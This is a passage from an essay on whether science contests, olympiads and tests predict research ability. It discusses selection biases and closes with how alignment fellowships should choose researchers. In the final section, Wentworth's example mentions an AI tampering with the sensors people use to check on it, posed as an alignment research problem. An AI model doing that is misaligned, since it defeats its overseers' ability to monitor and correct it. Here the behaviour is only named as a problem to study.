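The Science Talent Search, which began in 1942 under Westinghouse and is now sponsored by the drug company Regeneron, works very differently. American high-school seniors submit original research, in reports that Society for Science's *Science Talent Search Alumni* compares to graduate theses. The Scientist (1991) reported that most entrants spent two years on their projects. Of all these contests, it comes closest to testing teenagers' research taste.

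Most accounts of its success are again lists of prizes. Marsa's *Do High School Science Competitions Predict Success?* counts five Nobel Prizes, two Fields Medals and 28 members of the National Academy of Sciences among the first 2,080 finalists. A later tally, in Surf Wiki's copy of the Wikipedia article, has 13 Nobel Prizes among 2,920 finalists. The number of finalists grew by 40% between the two counts, but the number of Nobel Prizes more than doubled, presumably because those prizes tend to come decades after the work. Any such count will therefore underrate recent finalists. It also provides no comparison with equally able students who never entered.

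Education researcher Rena Subotnik followed about 100 semifinalists from the 1983 contest, including nine of the ten top winners. About one semifinalist in eight becomes a finalist. Science News (1997), whose publisher ran the contest, reported that nearly all of them had intended to go into science. By 1988, when most had finished college, 22 of the 94 still in the study (15 of the 37 women and 7 of the 57 men) had left science. By their early thirties, about half of the group were still in science, many in applied fields such as medicine, and only a few had established academic research careers.

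Losing 23% of the semifinalists by the end of college is a good record compared with science students in general. Science News reports that, nationally, 50% of students who began in the physical or biological sciences switched to other fields, as did 60% of those who began in mathematics. The comparison is not exact, because someone who moved from physics to engineering would count as a switcher only in the national data.

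A contest could be good at finding research ability and still have a disappointing record if colleges then discouraged its winners. One student who left science had loved doing research for the contest, then found that college science meant three years of memorising facts. Another got a place in a laboratory where her job was cutting out fish eyes, and she later became a business writer. Those who stayed were more likely to have had a scientist take an interest in them.

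### Do open-ended contests predict research better?

Subotnik considers a research paper a better measure of talent than a test. Samuel Whalen, of Northwestern University's Center for Talent Development, told Science News that the contest's entrants have "a knack for asking interesting questions". That is plausible, and if it's right, project contests should be better than timed exams at finding people who can choose problems. But Subotnik's follow-up and the prize counts can't show whether they are, because neither includes anyone selected by a timed exam.

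We can't learn much about which contest better predicts research success by comparing their prize counts. About 0.2% of the IMO contestants in Agarwal and Gaule's study won a Fields Medal, compared with 0.1% of the Science Talent Search finalists in Marsa's count. But many of those finalists worked in biology, chemistry or physics, and 0.1% is only two people. The two groups also overlap. Eric Lander, later a leader in genome sequencing, won the 1974 Science Talent Search with a paper on number theory and won a silver medal at that year's IMO.

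Judges of project contests also have to work out whose taste they are assessing, because a student working in a university laboratory may get the question, the equipment and a lot of advice from a supervisor. The Scientist reported complaints that most winners had unusually strong science backgrounds. But about a quarter of Subotnik's group had no parent with a college degree, so privilege does not fully explain the results.

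Researchers also disagree about psychological tests. Wai and Brown, who mostly study cognitive ability, acknowledge that long-term studies built around creativity tests have favoured creative aptitude over cognitive ability as a predictor. These tests are open-ended, but people taking them typically have to produce many original ideas in a few minutes, which is very different from spending two years on a project.

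None of these studies fairly compared timed exams with research projects. A fair comparison would give the same teenagers both, have judges score the projects without knowing the exam results, and check which score better predicted their research twenty years later. There is better evidence for timed tests, but mainly because researchers kept the scores of thousands of test-takers and followed them up, including those who never became famous. For now, recruiters have no good reason to rank a Science Talent Search finalist above an olympiad medallist, or the other way round.

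## Why do some studies find that early winners and later achievers are different people?

A review published in *Science* in December 2025 seems to contradict much of the evidence from olympiads and early tests. In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) concluded that the best young performers and the best adults are mostly different people. They also found that, among top adults, the very best had been weaker than their peers when young. The first finding is correct, but we would expect it even if early success were a strong predictor. The second is harder to explain, and at least part of it may come from how people entered the groups that the review compares.

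### The overlap between young stars and adult stars

The review covers 19 datasets on 34,839 top adult performers, including Nobel laureates, Olympic champions, leading chess players and famous composers. The best data come from sport, where 82% of teenagers who competed internationally never did so as adults, and 72% of adults who competed internationally had not done so as teenagers.

Güllich and colleagues combine these two percentages by dividing the number of people in both groups by the number in either. For example, if 252 of 1,400 junior internationals (18%) also compete internationally as adults, and another 648 adults compete internationally without having done so as juniors, there are 2,048 people in total. The 252 in both groups are 12% of that total, so nearly 90% competed internationally at only one age.

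The same calculation gives nearly 90% when comparing the world's top ten under-14 chess players with the adult top ten. It also gives about 90% for "top" school pupils and "top" university students in the UK, but there the "top" university students are all the graduates of a set of leading universities, however well they did.

### Nobel laureates and runners-up

The review supports its claim that the very best started out behind by comparing people at the top with people just below them. One comparison is between 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry and 1,595 nominees who never won. Early in the 28 years before the award or nomination, the future laureates ranked lower by citations than the future nominees.

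Another study compares 45 German Nobel laureates with 307 winners of Germany's highest national science award. The laureates were less likely to have held a scholarship as students, took longer to become full professors, and had studied or worked in more disciplines. Combining several such comparisons, Güllich and colleagues estimate that laureates' backgrounds were on average 0.58 standard deviations broader. If breadth follows a bell curve in both groups, a random laureate would have a broader background than a random scientist from the comparison group about 66% of the time (an AUC of 0.66).

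"Early performance" here means citations, scholarships and promotions, which all come at university or later, so this evidence doesn't cover school contests. The comparison groups are also highly accomplished, so an olympiad medallist who was nominated for a Nobel Prize but didn't win would count as a weaker performer. Such comparisons may help explain who wins a Nobel Prize among scientists who are already eminent, but they are little help in choosing between applicants in their twenties.

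The chess evidence is very thin. Güllich and colleagues compare 15 players who reached the world top three with nine who peaked between fourth and tenth. At their peak, the top-three players were 48 points ahead on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, but at 14 they had been 62 points behind. A player with a 62-point lead is expected to score about 59% against the weaker player, so the groups were fairly close at 14.

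The review names Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, as less remarkable when young. A commenter on The Common Reader points out that he was in India's adult national team at 15, national champion at 16 and a grandmaster at 18. Players who turned 14 in different decades also had very different access to computers and rated tournaments, which could easily shift an average based on so few people.

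### Why might breadth help?

Güllich and colleagues propose three explanations. Their "search-and-match" hypothesis is that people who try several disciplines are more likely to find one that suits them. The "enhanced-learning-capital" hypothesis is that varied experience makes people better learners, because they meet more kinds of problem and discover which ways of studying work for them. The "limited-risks" hypothesis is that people who don't specialise early are less likely to burn out, get injured or become stuck in a field they no longer enjoy.

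World-class athletes do fit this picture. On average, they had played two other sports over nine years of childhood and adolescence, and had started their main sport later than national-class athletes. But the athletes chose how to spend their time, so we can't tell from this pattern whether breadth made them better. Someone with unusual physical gifts can start late and still reach the top.

The review's most interesting evidence for research taste is a study of "hot streaks", periods of several years in which someone produces a cluster of unusually influential work. The study covered 20,040 scientists, as well as artists and film directors. Hot streaks tended to follow years in which people had worked across different subjects or styles. Because the study compares different periods of the same careers, differences in talent between people can't fully explain this pattern. It fits the idea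 that researchers explore until they find a good problem and then stay with it. However, the study would miss researchers who explored just as widely and found nothing, because they would have no hot streak.

In *Is talented youth nurtured the wrong way?*, a press release from his university, RPTU, Güllich recommends supporting young people in two or three disciplines, which can be as far apart as geography and philosophy. The review offers more radical advice on admissions, arguing that "early top performance is not a sensible selection criterion" for programmes that want to develop the best adults.

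### How a 10% overlap can hide a large advantage

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 young people are stars at 15, that 100 of the same 10,000 are stars twenty years later, and that the two groups overlap by 10% on the review's measure. Then 18 people were stars both times, since 18 is about 10% of the 182 people who were ever stars. A young star had an 18% chance of becoming an adult star. The other 82 adult stars came from the remaining 9,900 people, whose chance was 0.8%. Young stars were therefore about 22 times as likely as the others to become adult stars, even though about 90% of the people who were ever stars were stars at only one age.

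A 90% turnover at the top is no reason to think that early performance predicts poorly, because even a strong correlation produces only a small overlap. If performance at both ages follows a bell curve, early and adult performance would have to correlate at about 0.6 for 18 of the 100 young stars to stay at the top. At a correlation of 0.4, only about nine would. For comparison, the correlation between IMO scores and later success in mathematics was about 0.28.

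Some of the review's other overlaps could never have been large. Güllich and colleagues report that the top 1% of children by cognitive ability and the top 5% of earners are 99% different people. But because there are five times as many top earners as top children, the overlap would be only 20% even if every one of those children became a top earner. Chance alone would produce an overlap of 0.8%, so the reported 1% does suggest that childhood ability is a weak guide to very high pay, though pay is a poor measure of research.

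Güllich and colleagues acknowledge the general point. In seven samples totaling 1.8 million athletes, they found that the odds of competing internationally as an adult (the chance of doing so divided by the chance of not doing so) were 49 times as high for junior internationals as for other young athletes. If 18% of the junior internationals succeeded, their probability of success was about 41 times as high.

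The disagreement is then about the purpose of selection. A country that wants to find most of its future champions will fail if it looks only at junior champions, because over 70% of adult internationals were not among them. But selecting early winners can still help a programme with a fixed number of places. If it had 100 places for the imaginary population above, it would get 18 future stars by admitting the young stars and one by drawing names at random. To get more than 18, it would need better information about everyone else.

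### How selection shrinks a correlation

Base rates explain the small overlap, but to explain why the best adults had been weaker when young, we need to look at how selection affects a correlation.

Range restriction is the shrinking of a correlation when we observe only people who already scored high. Suppose that a contest has a predictive validity of 0.40 among all applicants, and that a programme admits the top 10% by contest score. Everyone admitted scored at least 1.28 standard deviations above the average applicant. Their scores are bunched together, with a standard deviation only 0.41 times that of the whole pool. If r is the validity in the pool and u is this ratio of 0.41, the correlation among those admitted is

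r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

The numerator, 0.40 × 0.41 = 0.164, is how much performance still varies with contest scores. The denominator is how much performance varies in total. Selection doesn't change the variance that scores don't predict, which is 1 − 0.16 = 0.84, but it shrinks the variance they do predict from 0.16 to 0.16 × 0.41² = 0.027. The square root of their sum is 0.93, and 0.164 divided by 0.93 is about 0.18.

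A contest whose scores have a 0.40 correlation with later performance among all applicants will therefore show a correlation of only 0.18 among the people admitted. The contest is still just as useful, because the admitted group performs 0.70 standard deviations better than the average applicant would have, and someone who scored one standard deviation higher is still expected to perform 0.40 standard deviations better. *Right-Tail Range Restriction* (Kell and Wai, 2019) warns that the same problem can affect research on experts, who by definition come from the top end of the scale.

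Range restriction can make a positive correlation very small, but it can't make it negative. Güllich and colleagues argue that neither restricted range nor regression to the mean (the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by less extreme ones) can explain their findings, because neither would produce a negative association. That is a good answer to those two objections, but another kind of selection can reverse a correlation.

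### How selection reverses a correlation

Collider bias is a false or reversed correlation that appears when people enter a sample because of the traits being compared. In the toy example in *Berksons paradox* (2015), a university gives applicants separate marks out of 100 for contests and job performance, and accepts those whose marks total at least 150. An applicant with 60 for contests needs at least 90 for job performance, while one with 100 needs only 50. If the two marks are unrelated and evenly spread among applicants, their correlation among accepted students is −0.5.

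Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* raised this possibility about the *Science* review, noting that short players do well in American professional basketball. A short man gets into the league only if he is exceptionally skilled, so being short can look like an advantage among professionals.

The geneticist Michel Nivard makes the full argument in a short preprint, *Negative associations between early and adult performance arise from collider selection bias* (2025). He simulated a population in which early and adult performance were positively related, then selected an elite based on both, and found that the relationship within the elite was negative. Nivard calls this negative slope "the mechanical consequence of selection", as quoted in Punditokraterne's Danish blog post *Selektions bias*.

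Nivard's argument works only if early performance helped people get into the elite sample directly, as well as through their adult performance. In an online discussion, MontyCarloHall suggested that the review had pooled people who were elite as children with people who were elite as adults, which would create the bias. But the comparisons behind the negative correlation don't pool the two groups. They start with successful adults and look back at their early years, which is one of the designs that another commenter on The Common Reader recommended for avoiding the problem.

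If adult performance alone decides who enters the sample, the ordinary range restriction formula applies, and a correlation of 0.40 between early and adult performance falls to 0.18 in the top 10%. A small direct influence of early performance on selection can remove the correlation or make it negative. Suppose we rank people by adult performance plus a tenth of early performance, both in standard deviations, and again keep the top 10%. The correlation among them is almost exactly zero. With a quarter of early performance instead of a tenth, it is −0.18.

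Such an influence is plausible for Nobel nominees. A scientist who became famous early may keep collecting nominations for decades because of that reputation, while an obscure one probably needs a major discovery to be nominated at all. National-class athletes may likewise keep places in squads or leagues partly because coaches remember them as promising juniors. It is much less plausible for the chess players, whose world ranking depends on their results, but that comparison includes only 24 people.

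*Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a later preprint, supports Nivard's general point with real data as well as simulations. In long-term records from chess and athletics, predictors of success weakened or reversed depending on who remained in the sample and how narrowly the researchers defined the elite. This shows that selection can produce reversals like those in the review, but not that it produced all of them.

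Rutgers' *What Happens to Early Youth Sport Stars?* (2026), a guide for parents, accepts that young and adult stars overlap less than people think, but says that a negative correlation within an elite-only sample doesn't support slogans such as "early success hurts you". Similarly, even if Nobel laureates started more slowly than other nominees, it wouldn't follow that a programme should prefer applicants with lower scores.

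### Norvig's remark about programming contests

The best-known claim of this kind about programmers comes from Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research. In a talk called "How Computers Learn", which catonmat excerpts, he said that Google had applied machine learning to its hiring and found, to his surprise, that winning programming contests was a negative factor for performance on the job. He suggested that contest winners are used to producing solutions fast, while people do better on the job when they go slowly and make sure things are right.

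*No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers* (2017) describes a model that a Google team built in the mid-2000s to find out which features of its employees predicted good performance. The model gave each feature a positive or negative score, and the score for taking part in programming contests was negative. In a model with many features, a negative score usually means that contest participants did worse than colleagues who were similar in other respects, such as education. They could still have done better than the average colleague.

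Norvig has since withdrawn the finding. He explained that the correlation was real in a small initial dataset but disappeared when Google gathered more data. He concluded that anyone who collects data on many rare events will find some spurious correlations and can then make up a story about them. People still repeat his story about speed and reflection, presumably because it was plausible.

Norvig's claim would have been weak evidence about contests even if it had held up, because the model behind it covered only people Google had hired. *Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good* (2015) points out that the negative correlation obviously can't hold in the general population, where most people can't code at all.

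Norvig described a similar result in the book *Coders at Work*, which *Interviewing* (2010) quotes. Google's interviewers scored candidates from one to four, and among the people Google hired, getting the worst score from one interviewer was one of the best signs of later success. Google hired a candidate with such a score only if something else in the application was very impressive, so the ones it hired were unusually strong in other ways.

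### When a programme uses a contest and something else

Most employers and fellowships combine a contest or test score with other evidence. Suppose a programme adds each applicant's contest score to their score on an independent signal, such as a work sample, and admits the top 10% by total. Both signals have a validity of 0.40.

The contest score makes up half of the total, so the two have a correlation of 0.71 in the whole pool (1 divided by the square root of 2). Later performance has a correlation of 0.57 with the total (0.40 + 0.40, divided by the square root of 2). Selecting the top 10% removes 83% of the variation in the total, since 1 − 0.41² is 0.83. Selection also removes what the contest score and later performance shared through the total, which is 0.83 × 0.71 × 0.57, or about 0.33. Subtracting this from the original 0.40 leaves 0.07.

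To turn that into a correlation, we divide it by the two standard deviations among the people admitted (0.76 for contest scores and 0.86 for performance), which gives about 0.10.

Now suppose the contest has a validity of only 0.20 and the other signal 0.50. Performance then correlates 0.49 with the total. Selection subtracts 0.83 × 0.71 × 0.49, or about 0.29, from the original 0.20, which leaves −0.09. Dividing by the standard deviations of 0.76 and 0.89 gives a correlation of about −0.13.

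| Rule for admitting the top 10% | Contest's validity among applicants | Contest's correlation with performance among those admitted | Average performance of those admitted, in standard deviations above the average applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest alone | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| Contest plus a signal with validity 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Contest plus a signal with validity 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.13 | 0.87 |

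Adding a second signal with validity 0.40 greatly improves admissions but makes the contest look worse. In the last row, someone who studied only the people admitted would conclude that contest skill was slightly harmful, even though applicants with higher contest scores perform better on average.

The negative figure is still a sign of a mistake. The programme gave both signals equal weight, when the contest should have had only two-fifths the weight of the other signal. With equal weights, the people admitted perform 0.87 standard deviations above the average applicant, slightly worse than the 0.88 the programme would get by ignoring the contest. With the right weights they would reach 0.95, and the contest's correlation with performance among them would be about 0.04. So if Google's original result had held up, a reasonable response would have been to give contests less weight in hiring,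 without treating them as a bad sign.

The distortion gets worse if the strongest applicants go elsewhere. Allen Downey's *Berkson Goes to College* describes a hypothetical second-tier college that admits students with a combined mathematics and verbal score of at least 1220, but loses most of those with 1320 or more to better colleges. Most of the remaining students have similar totals, so those with higher scores on one test tend to have lower scores on the other, with a correlation of about −0.8. An alignment fellowship whose best applicants take jobs at AI labs would have a milder version of this problem.

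Small cohorts make all these effects harder to detect. In a cohort of 120 people, chance typically moves a correlation by about 0.09, so one cohort is too small to reliably distinguish the 0.10 in the table from zero, or the 0.18 from 0.10. This applies to the MATS coding test too. A programme that admitted people on the test score alone can run the range restriction formula backwards to estimate the test's validity among all applicants. If it also used interviews, references or mentors' impressions, it needs to know how much each counted. The cleanest solution is to admit a few people regardless of their scores and see how they do, or to follow the later work of rejected applicants.

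## What does research require that contests do not test?

A contest score can predict research success even if the contest leaves out much of what researchers do. Contests don't test whether someone can find a good problem, learn what others have tried, or work out whether a conjecture is true. It is much less certain that these abilities are only weakly related to doing well in contests. There is hardly any evidence for the claim that training for contests makes people worse at research.

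### What mathematicians say

IMO contestants have about an hour and a half for each problem. Someone else has chosen the problems, and each has a short solution. Terence Tao, who won an IMO gold medal at 13 and later a Fields Medal, told MasterClass that he once thought professional mathematicians worked in much the same way, with some authority giving them big, difficult problems to solve and hand back.

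In *On requests for career advice*, Tao calls contests and research "very different activities". Someone with olympiad training may finish individual steps of a research problem quickly, but most of the work is slower and involves reading the literature, applying known techniques, trying special cases and looking for counterexamples. A problem generally takes months, and sometimes the best plan is to leave it for a couple of years and build skill on related problems. Tao also thinks researchers need to know what their favourite methods can't do, so that they don't waste time on a doomed approach.

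The geometer William Thurston, another Fields medallist, objected in *Mathematical Education* (1990) that contests reward quickness over depth and favour puzzles with a hidden trick over problems that need a systematic approach. He compared them to spelling bees, since good spelling has some connection with good writing but a champion speller may not write well. Thurston accepted that some top contestants become good mathematicians, but he worried more about slower students who might give up because of their scores.

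A LessWrong post, *Great Mathematicians on Math Competitions and “Genius”*, collects similar remarks. Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, told contestants at the 2001 IMO that research differs from contests in scale and novelty. He used "novelty" to mean that researchers don't know for sure what they are trying to prove, or whether it is true. A contestant told to prove a statement can assume it is true, but a researcher may have to spend half the time looking for a counterexample.

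G. H. Hardy, attacking the Cambridge Tripos, argued that no exam can test originality. In his view, the only test of originality in mathematics is original work, which nobody can do under exam conditions, so examiners who try to test it end up setting problems that depend on tricks.

Timothy Gowers comes closest to describing research taste. He thinks mental speed matters less than strategic ability, such as picking problems likely to be fruitful, knowing when to drop a line of thought, and sketching an argument before filling in the details. Gowers (2011) later compared IMO problems with research problems in Ramsey theory, an area of mathematics that has supplied both, and concluded that the fundamental differences have nothing to do with subject matter. Smirnov (2011) used games and colouring puzzles to show similarities as well as differences in a companion chapter, *How do Research Problems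 Compare with IMO Problems?*

Alexander Grothendieck, who rebuilt much of algebraic geometry, remembered feeling slow and clumsy beside fellow students who picked up new ideas as if at play. Most of them became distinguished mathematicians, but he thought they had left no very profound mark, because they worked within a framework that others had set out and never felt like disturbing it. His recollection supports the view that quick students tend to do well in research, though he didn't think they did the most original work. Olympiad records suggest otherwise, since gold medallists have won far more than their share of Fields Medals.

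These mathematicians know what research is like, and they agree that contests leave out a large part of it. Their judgments about who will succeed are less reliable, because they generalise from people they happened to know. The post's author also chose the quotations to show that contests are misleading.

One commenter objected that contests are very good predictors compared with anything else available at that age, and that the top 100 olympiad contestants would probably include a future Fields medallist. The post's author replied that a great research supervisor could predict better after talking to students for a few hours. Neither offered data, but the guess about a Fields medallist is reasonable. About five of the 371 gold medallists in Agarwal and Gaule's study won Fields Medals. At that rate, 100 gold medallists picked at random would include at least one winner about three times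 in four.

### Chen's reply

In a 2016 blog post, Evan Chen, who coaches olympiad students, agreed that olympiads are very different from research but wished people would stop pointing it out. He noted that nobody tells a table tennis champion that table tennis isn't tennis. Chen thinks people compare olympiads with research only because both are called "math", which makes contests sound like a lesser version of research.

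Chen says he hears the remark only when someone is belittling a medallist. He argues that olympiads were never meant to produce researchers. They give teenagers something hard to work on and friends who enjoy the same things, and many of those teenagers will be more useful outside mathematics. After reading the comments, he conceded that the remark helps some students, such as those whose parents steer them away from mathematics because of low contest scores.

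Chen is right that a medal is worth having for its own sake. But if olympiads were never meant to find researchers, a fellowship that uses them to do so needs separate evidence that they work. Chen also concedes more than he needs to when he says both sides agree that contests and research are "not so correlated". IMO scores predict later mathematical output about as well as one could expect from a two-day exam.

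Chen's later essay, *Lessons from math olympiads*, is a better defence of contests as preparation for research. Chen argues that contests teach people to think about things that are not well defined, such as when to use the probabilistic method, which proves that an object exists by showing that a random choice has some chance of producing it. Chen's rule of thumb is to try it when a monkey could find the object, but no exact rule works every time. Contestants also have to judge whether they are making progress and when to give up on an approach. Many plan their own training, since few school teachers can help with olympiad problems.

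Gowers lists some of the same abilities, so contests probably exercise part of research taste on a small scale. But contestants find out within hours or days whether their judgement was right, and researchers often can't. Chen's evidence is his own experience as a contestant and coach, so we can't tell from it how far that judgement carries over to research.

### Do people who solve set problems well also do well on open-ended ones?

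Psychologists have tested the same people on both kinds of problem, though usually schoolchildren or students, and on tasks much easier than olympiad problems. In *Cognitive processes in well-defined and ill-defined problem solving*, Schraw, Dunkle and Bendixen (1995) predicted that performance on well-defined problems, which have one guaranteed answer, would be independent of performance on ill-defined problems, which have several possible answers, and their results agreed. Participants' beliefs about knowledge and how people acquire it were related only to performance on the ill-defined problems.

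Other results suggest that the two abilities overlap. Shin, Jonassen and McGee (2003), in *Predictors of well‐structured and ill‐structured problem solving in an astronomy simulation*, gave students well-structured and ill-structured astronomy problems. Knowledge of astronomy and skill at justifying an answer predicted scores on both. Attitudes to science and the ability to monitor one's own thinking predicted scores only on the ill-structured problems.

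In an earlier thesis from the same line of work, *The Relationship Between Well-Structured And Ill-Structured Problem Solving In Multimedia Simulation*, Hong (1998) set out to test whether the skills for solving well-structured problems are necessary but not sufficient for solving ill-structured ones. If they are, a fellowship should use a contest score to screen out weak applicants and then ignore it when ranking the rest. Hong found that different traits predict scores on the two kinds of problem, but this doesn't establish that solving ill-structured problems requires the skills for well-structured ones.

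The answer can also depend on how researchers score the open-ended task. *Problem Space Matters* describes studies in which children took a standard intelligence test made of pattern puzzles and did an open-ended task using the same kind of pattern. The two scores didn't correlate. But when the researchers split the open-ended score into one part for systematic reasoning and one for varied ideas, the reasoning part correlated with the intelligence test and the other part correlated with a test of creative drawing.

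Sternberg, Todhunter and colleagues (2020) tested 219 students at a selective American university in three separate studies, reported in *The Relation of Scientific Creativity and Evaluation of Scientific Impact*. Students took two seven-minute reasoning tests. In one they picked the odd one out from five groups of letters, and in the other they continued a series of numbers.

The participants then did three kinds of research task with no time limit. First, they saw 20 published papers and guessed which ten were highly cited. Next, they proposed a study on a question about human behaviour that they considered important. Finally, they worked on scientific reasoning problems, such as thinking of reasons why a girl might cry when her nanny collects her from nursery, or designing an experiment to test whether coffee improves exam results.

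The table averages the correlations from the three studies, giving larger studies more weight. For example, the letter test correlated with proposing a study at 0.32 among 59 students, 0.22 among 54 and 0.04 among 106, for a weighted average of 0.16.

| Research task | Correlation with letter test | Correlation with number test |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing a study of one's own | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Reasoning about a given scientific problem | 0.21 | 0.19 |
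| Recognising highly cited papers | 0.13 | 0.14 |

All six correlations are positive and small. *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?* (Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues, 2021) combined 30 studies and found a correlation of about the same size, 0.16, between intelligence tests and creative achievement.

The true relationships are probably stronger, because short tests are noisy and noise lowers correlations. In the largest study, the letter test correlated at 0.32 with scientific reasoning. The two tests had reliabilities (the share of the variation in scores that isn't noise) of 0.64 and 0.78. Dividing 0.32 by the square root of 0.64 × 0.78 gives an estimated correlation of 0.45 for perfectly reliable tests.

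No such correction is possible for proposing a study, because each student proposed only one. Two markers mostly agreed on how good each proposal was, but one idea from one afternoon may be weak evidence of how good a student's ideas usually are.

In the largest study, students who reported their SAT mathematics scores averaged 746 out of 800, so differences between them were small. Because of this range restriction, the correlations are probably lower than they would be among students in general, but applicants to an alignment fellowship are also highly selected.

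Students who were good at recognising highly cited papers were hardly better than others at proposing studies, with an average correlation of 0.05 between the two tasks. Research taste includes both judging other people's questions and coming up with one's own, so a good test of one may not be a good test of the other. In the first two studies, students also rated the little-cited papers as more creative than the highly cited ones. One of the little-cited papers asked whether painting is as enriching for zoo elephants as people believe.

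This evidence doesn't settle how contest skill relates to research taste. A seven-minute letter puzzle is much less like research than an olympiad problem, which takes exploration and sustained effort. The publication counts in the IMO data don't separate skill at solving problems from skill at choosing them.

### Watching artists choose a problem

In the 1960s the psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi watched art students choose a problem and later looked at how their careers had turned out. Keith Sawyer, Csikszentmihalyi's former doctoral student, describes the study in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*. One at a time, 31 students at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago came into a studio containing 27 objects, including grapes, a gearshift and a glass prism. Each had an hour to choose some, arrange them and draw a still life.

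About half the students quickly settled on an arrangement and spent the rest of the hour developing the drawing. The others kept handling objects, rearranging them and starting again, some for 50 minutes. Art experts judged the second group's drawings more original.

Five years after graduation, the researchers traced 27 of the students and asked about gallery shows, sales and museum holdings. Those who had explored more were much more successful. Of the 11 who had explored least, eight had left art altogether. edCircuit, an education website, reports that the students who had explored more were still ahead eleven years after that.

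It is remarkable that an hour's drawing predicted anything about a career, but the sample is tiny. HKU's *Problem finding in art* says about half of the students had given up art. If that is true of the 27, five or six of the other 16 had also left. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 4% to 8% of the time. People leave art for many reasons, including money, and galleries may like the kind of work explorers make. The result also doesn't show that the explorers would have been worse at problems someone else had set.

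HKU mentions a 1985 replication by Moore with middle-school writers. The children had no careers to follow, so the study presumably replicated only the link between exploring and the quality of the work. *Problem Finding and Creativity* (Abdulla, Paek and colleagues, 2018) combined 40 studies with 6,649 participants. The overall correlation between problem finding and creativity was positive and about the same size as the one between divergent thinking (producing many varied ideas) and creative achievement.

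Many tests of problem finding have little in common with choosing a research problem. In *Which Divergent Thinking Index Is More Associated With Problem Finding Ability?* (2021), Abdulla Alabbasi, Reiter-Palmon and colleagues asked 90 sixth graders to list as many problems as they could about school, home and health. The number they listed correlated 0.70 with how many uses they could think of for a spoon, a wheel and a toothbrush, but only 0.14 with how many things they could see in abstract shapes. So the test may mostly measure how readily children list ideas about everyday things.

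Abdulla Alabbasi and colleagues also review earlier studies, in which correlations between divergent thinking and problem finding range from −0.18 to 0.75. In one, students who did better on a creativity test came up with more problems (a correlation of 0.41) but not better ones (−0.08), and researchers need a few good problems far more than a long list.

### Does contest training make people worse at research?

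The mathematicians' complaints are mostly milder. Thurston feared that contests discourage slower students, which is a loss to mathematics but doesn't harm the contestants. Tao's warning was about how young people spend their time. He told them not to neglect the "boring" parts of their education, because those prove more useful in the end. Chen accepts that some contest techniques, such as specialised inequalities, are probably useless elsewhere, and adds that the same is true of almost anything people train for.

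Years of contests might also leave people with bad habits, such as expecting every problem to have a neat answer or valuing only technical difficulty. One commenter on Chen's post, who had attended a summer programme full of olympiad students, said the students looked down on communication, teaching and anything else that wasn't a hard technical problem. Chen agreed that this was a fault in the olympiad community. But students who already felt that way may be the ones who enjoy contests. Norvig's finding that contest winners did worse at Google also disappeared with more data.

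Among IMO contestants who earned a mathematics doctorate, those with higher scores published more and were cited more, so contest training is unlikely to do severe harm. These results can't rule out a smaller harm, because high scorers may be able enough to succeed despite bad habits. Researchers could test for this by allocating training camp places by lottery among equally strong students, then comparing the problems chosen years later by those who did and didn't get a place.

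If contests teach people to start solving too soon, the habit may not be hard to interrupt. Reiter-Palmon and Murugavel (2018), in *The Effect of Problem Construction on Team Process and Creativity*, gave student teams a real-world problem and had some teams define the problem before trying to solve it. Those teams produced more original ideas, argued less and were more satisfied.

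## Which abilities does alignment research need most?

Alignment researchers disagree about which abilities the field needs most. Some think it lacks ideas that could solve the problem, so it needs people who can make progress where nobody knows how to begin. Others think senior researchers already have more good ideas than they can carry out, so the field needs people who can run experiments quickly and well. A coding test makes much more sense as a way to select researchers if the second group is right.

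### Searching under the streetlight

John Wentworth, who works mainly on alignment theory, makes the best-known case for the first view in *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024). He compares the field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, where he can see. Wentworth thinks most alignment researchers choose problems because they are easy, even though solving them would do little to help humanity survive.

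He uses two imaginary newcomers to explain how this could happen. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another field. Bob works on debate, a proposal in which AIs argue with each other so that people can judge their claims. He has some small results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Everyone can see that he is producing something, though nobody can easily measure whether it makes the world safer.

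Wentworth acknowledges that the same thing would happen if the easy problems were the right ones. So his story explains how the field could have gone wrong, but it isn't evidence that it has. He refers readers to earlier essays for that evidence.

Another newcomer, Carol, notices that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She wonders for a few seconds how anyone could manage without reliable sensors, sees no way to start, and turns back to something easier. Wentworth calls this "flinching away" and thinks people who do it will always find a justification afterwards. Unlike a stuck olympiad contestant, Carol can't be sure a solution exists.

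Wentworth blames recruitment through university effective altruism clubs, which he says attract fairly typical science and engineering students. He thinks people need roughly the ability and knowledge of a physics postdoc to make progress on the hard problems. The qualification itself doesn't matter to him, and he has only an undergraduate degree. In the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment*, he explained that he chose physicists mostly because they know so much applied mathematics, though he considers raw intelligence necessary too. People usually find a way into a hard alignment problem by noticing that it resembles something they already understand, and a contest taken at 17 measures very little of that knowledge.

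His evidence for physicists comes from people he has met, particularly at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. But people who attend have presumably already found something to work on, so they would seem good at getting started whatever their background. They could also be starting in the wrong direction.

One commenter doubted that the hard parts of alignment call for the kind of ability physicists have, and thought a willingness to stay confused was more important. Darwin and Einstein both went years without publishable results on their main questions. A second commenter was sceptical because they had seen no promising work of this kind from people who weren't also visibly very clever. A third pointed out that funders would struggle to choose whom to support if good work can go years without visible results. Anyone who runs a three-month fellowship faces the same difficulty.

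Leo Gao, an AI researcher, objected that Wentworth's argument would have dismissed much of the progress in AI. Many language researchers used to say that neural networks were only matching patterns and weren't a step towards real understanding. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, was unpopular with many academics. Gao thinks interpretability is in a similar position and could be either a dead end or the approach that eventually works. Wentworth largely agreed about interpretability, saying it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have.

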